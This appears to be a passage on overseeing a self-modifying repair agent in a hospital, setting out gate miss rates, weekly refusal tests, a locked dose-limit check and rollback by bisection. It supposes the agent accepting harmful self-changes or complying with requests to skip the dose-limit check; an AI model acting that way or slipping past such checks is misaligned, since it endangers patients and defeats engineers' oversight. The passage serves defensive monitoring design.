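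By the earlier figures, each change has a 0.0002 chance of being harmful and getting through the gate, so the limit of 50 changes keeps the total risk to about 1%. If the gate has been tested on only 59 harmful changes and caught them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%, and the limit should be 10. The reviews lower the total risk only if they find harmful changes that the gate missed. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these, the chance that a harmful one remains after 1,000 changes falls from 18% to about 2%. A harmful change may run for weeks before a review, so patients still need the locked dose-limit check.

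The full test has to use the agent with all its accumulated notes, since a fresh copy would not show their effect. It should also include requests the agent ought to refuse, such as skipping the dose-limit check to clear a queue. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the agent has to stay safe both when a change is accepted and when it is used later. The hospital could therefore check a note or tool again whenever the agent applies it to a new kind of fault.

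Limits for the full test, which the hospital repeats every week, have to allow for chance. If the original agent refuses 98% of improper requests and each test contains 200 new ones, it will carry out four per test on average. A limit of eight failures would produce about one false alarm a year, and a limit of ten about one every eight years. With the higher limit, a test would detect a fall to 90% refusal about 99% of the time, but a fall to 95% only about 40% of the time. Three weekly tests would probably detect the smaller fall. The hospital could investigate at nine failures and stop at eleven.

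Self-made changes should stop immediately if an overdose order gets through a locked test, or if the score on the practice faults is below 72 or above the upper limit of 88. A program that the agent can't edit should apply these rules. While people investigate, the agent can still restart the service and move work to a spare server, but it should leave other repairs to the engineer on call.

If one change caused the failure, engineers can find it by testing the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then halving the remaining range until one change is left. With ten changes, this takes at most four tests. If no single change caused the failure, the cause is probably drift, and engineers should return to the last good version and restore only the changes worth keeping.

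The hospital can also stop accepting changes when there is little left to gain. Sahoo and colleagues found that early cycles improved quality most for the resources used, and they ended a task after three cycles with almost no change in quality. Each further change carries about the same risk as the first, so the agent should stop adding notes once further notes no longer help it repair faults.
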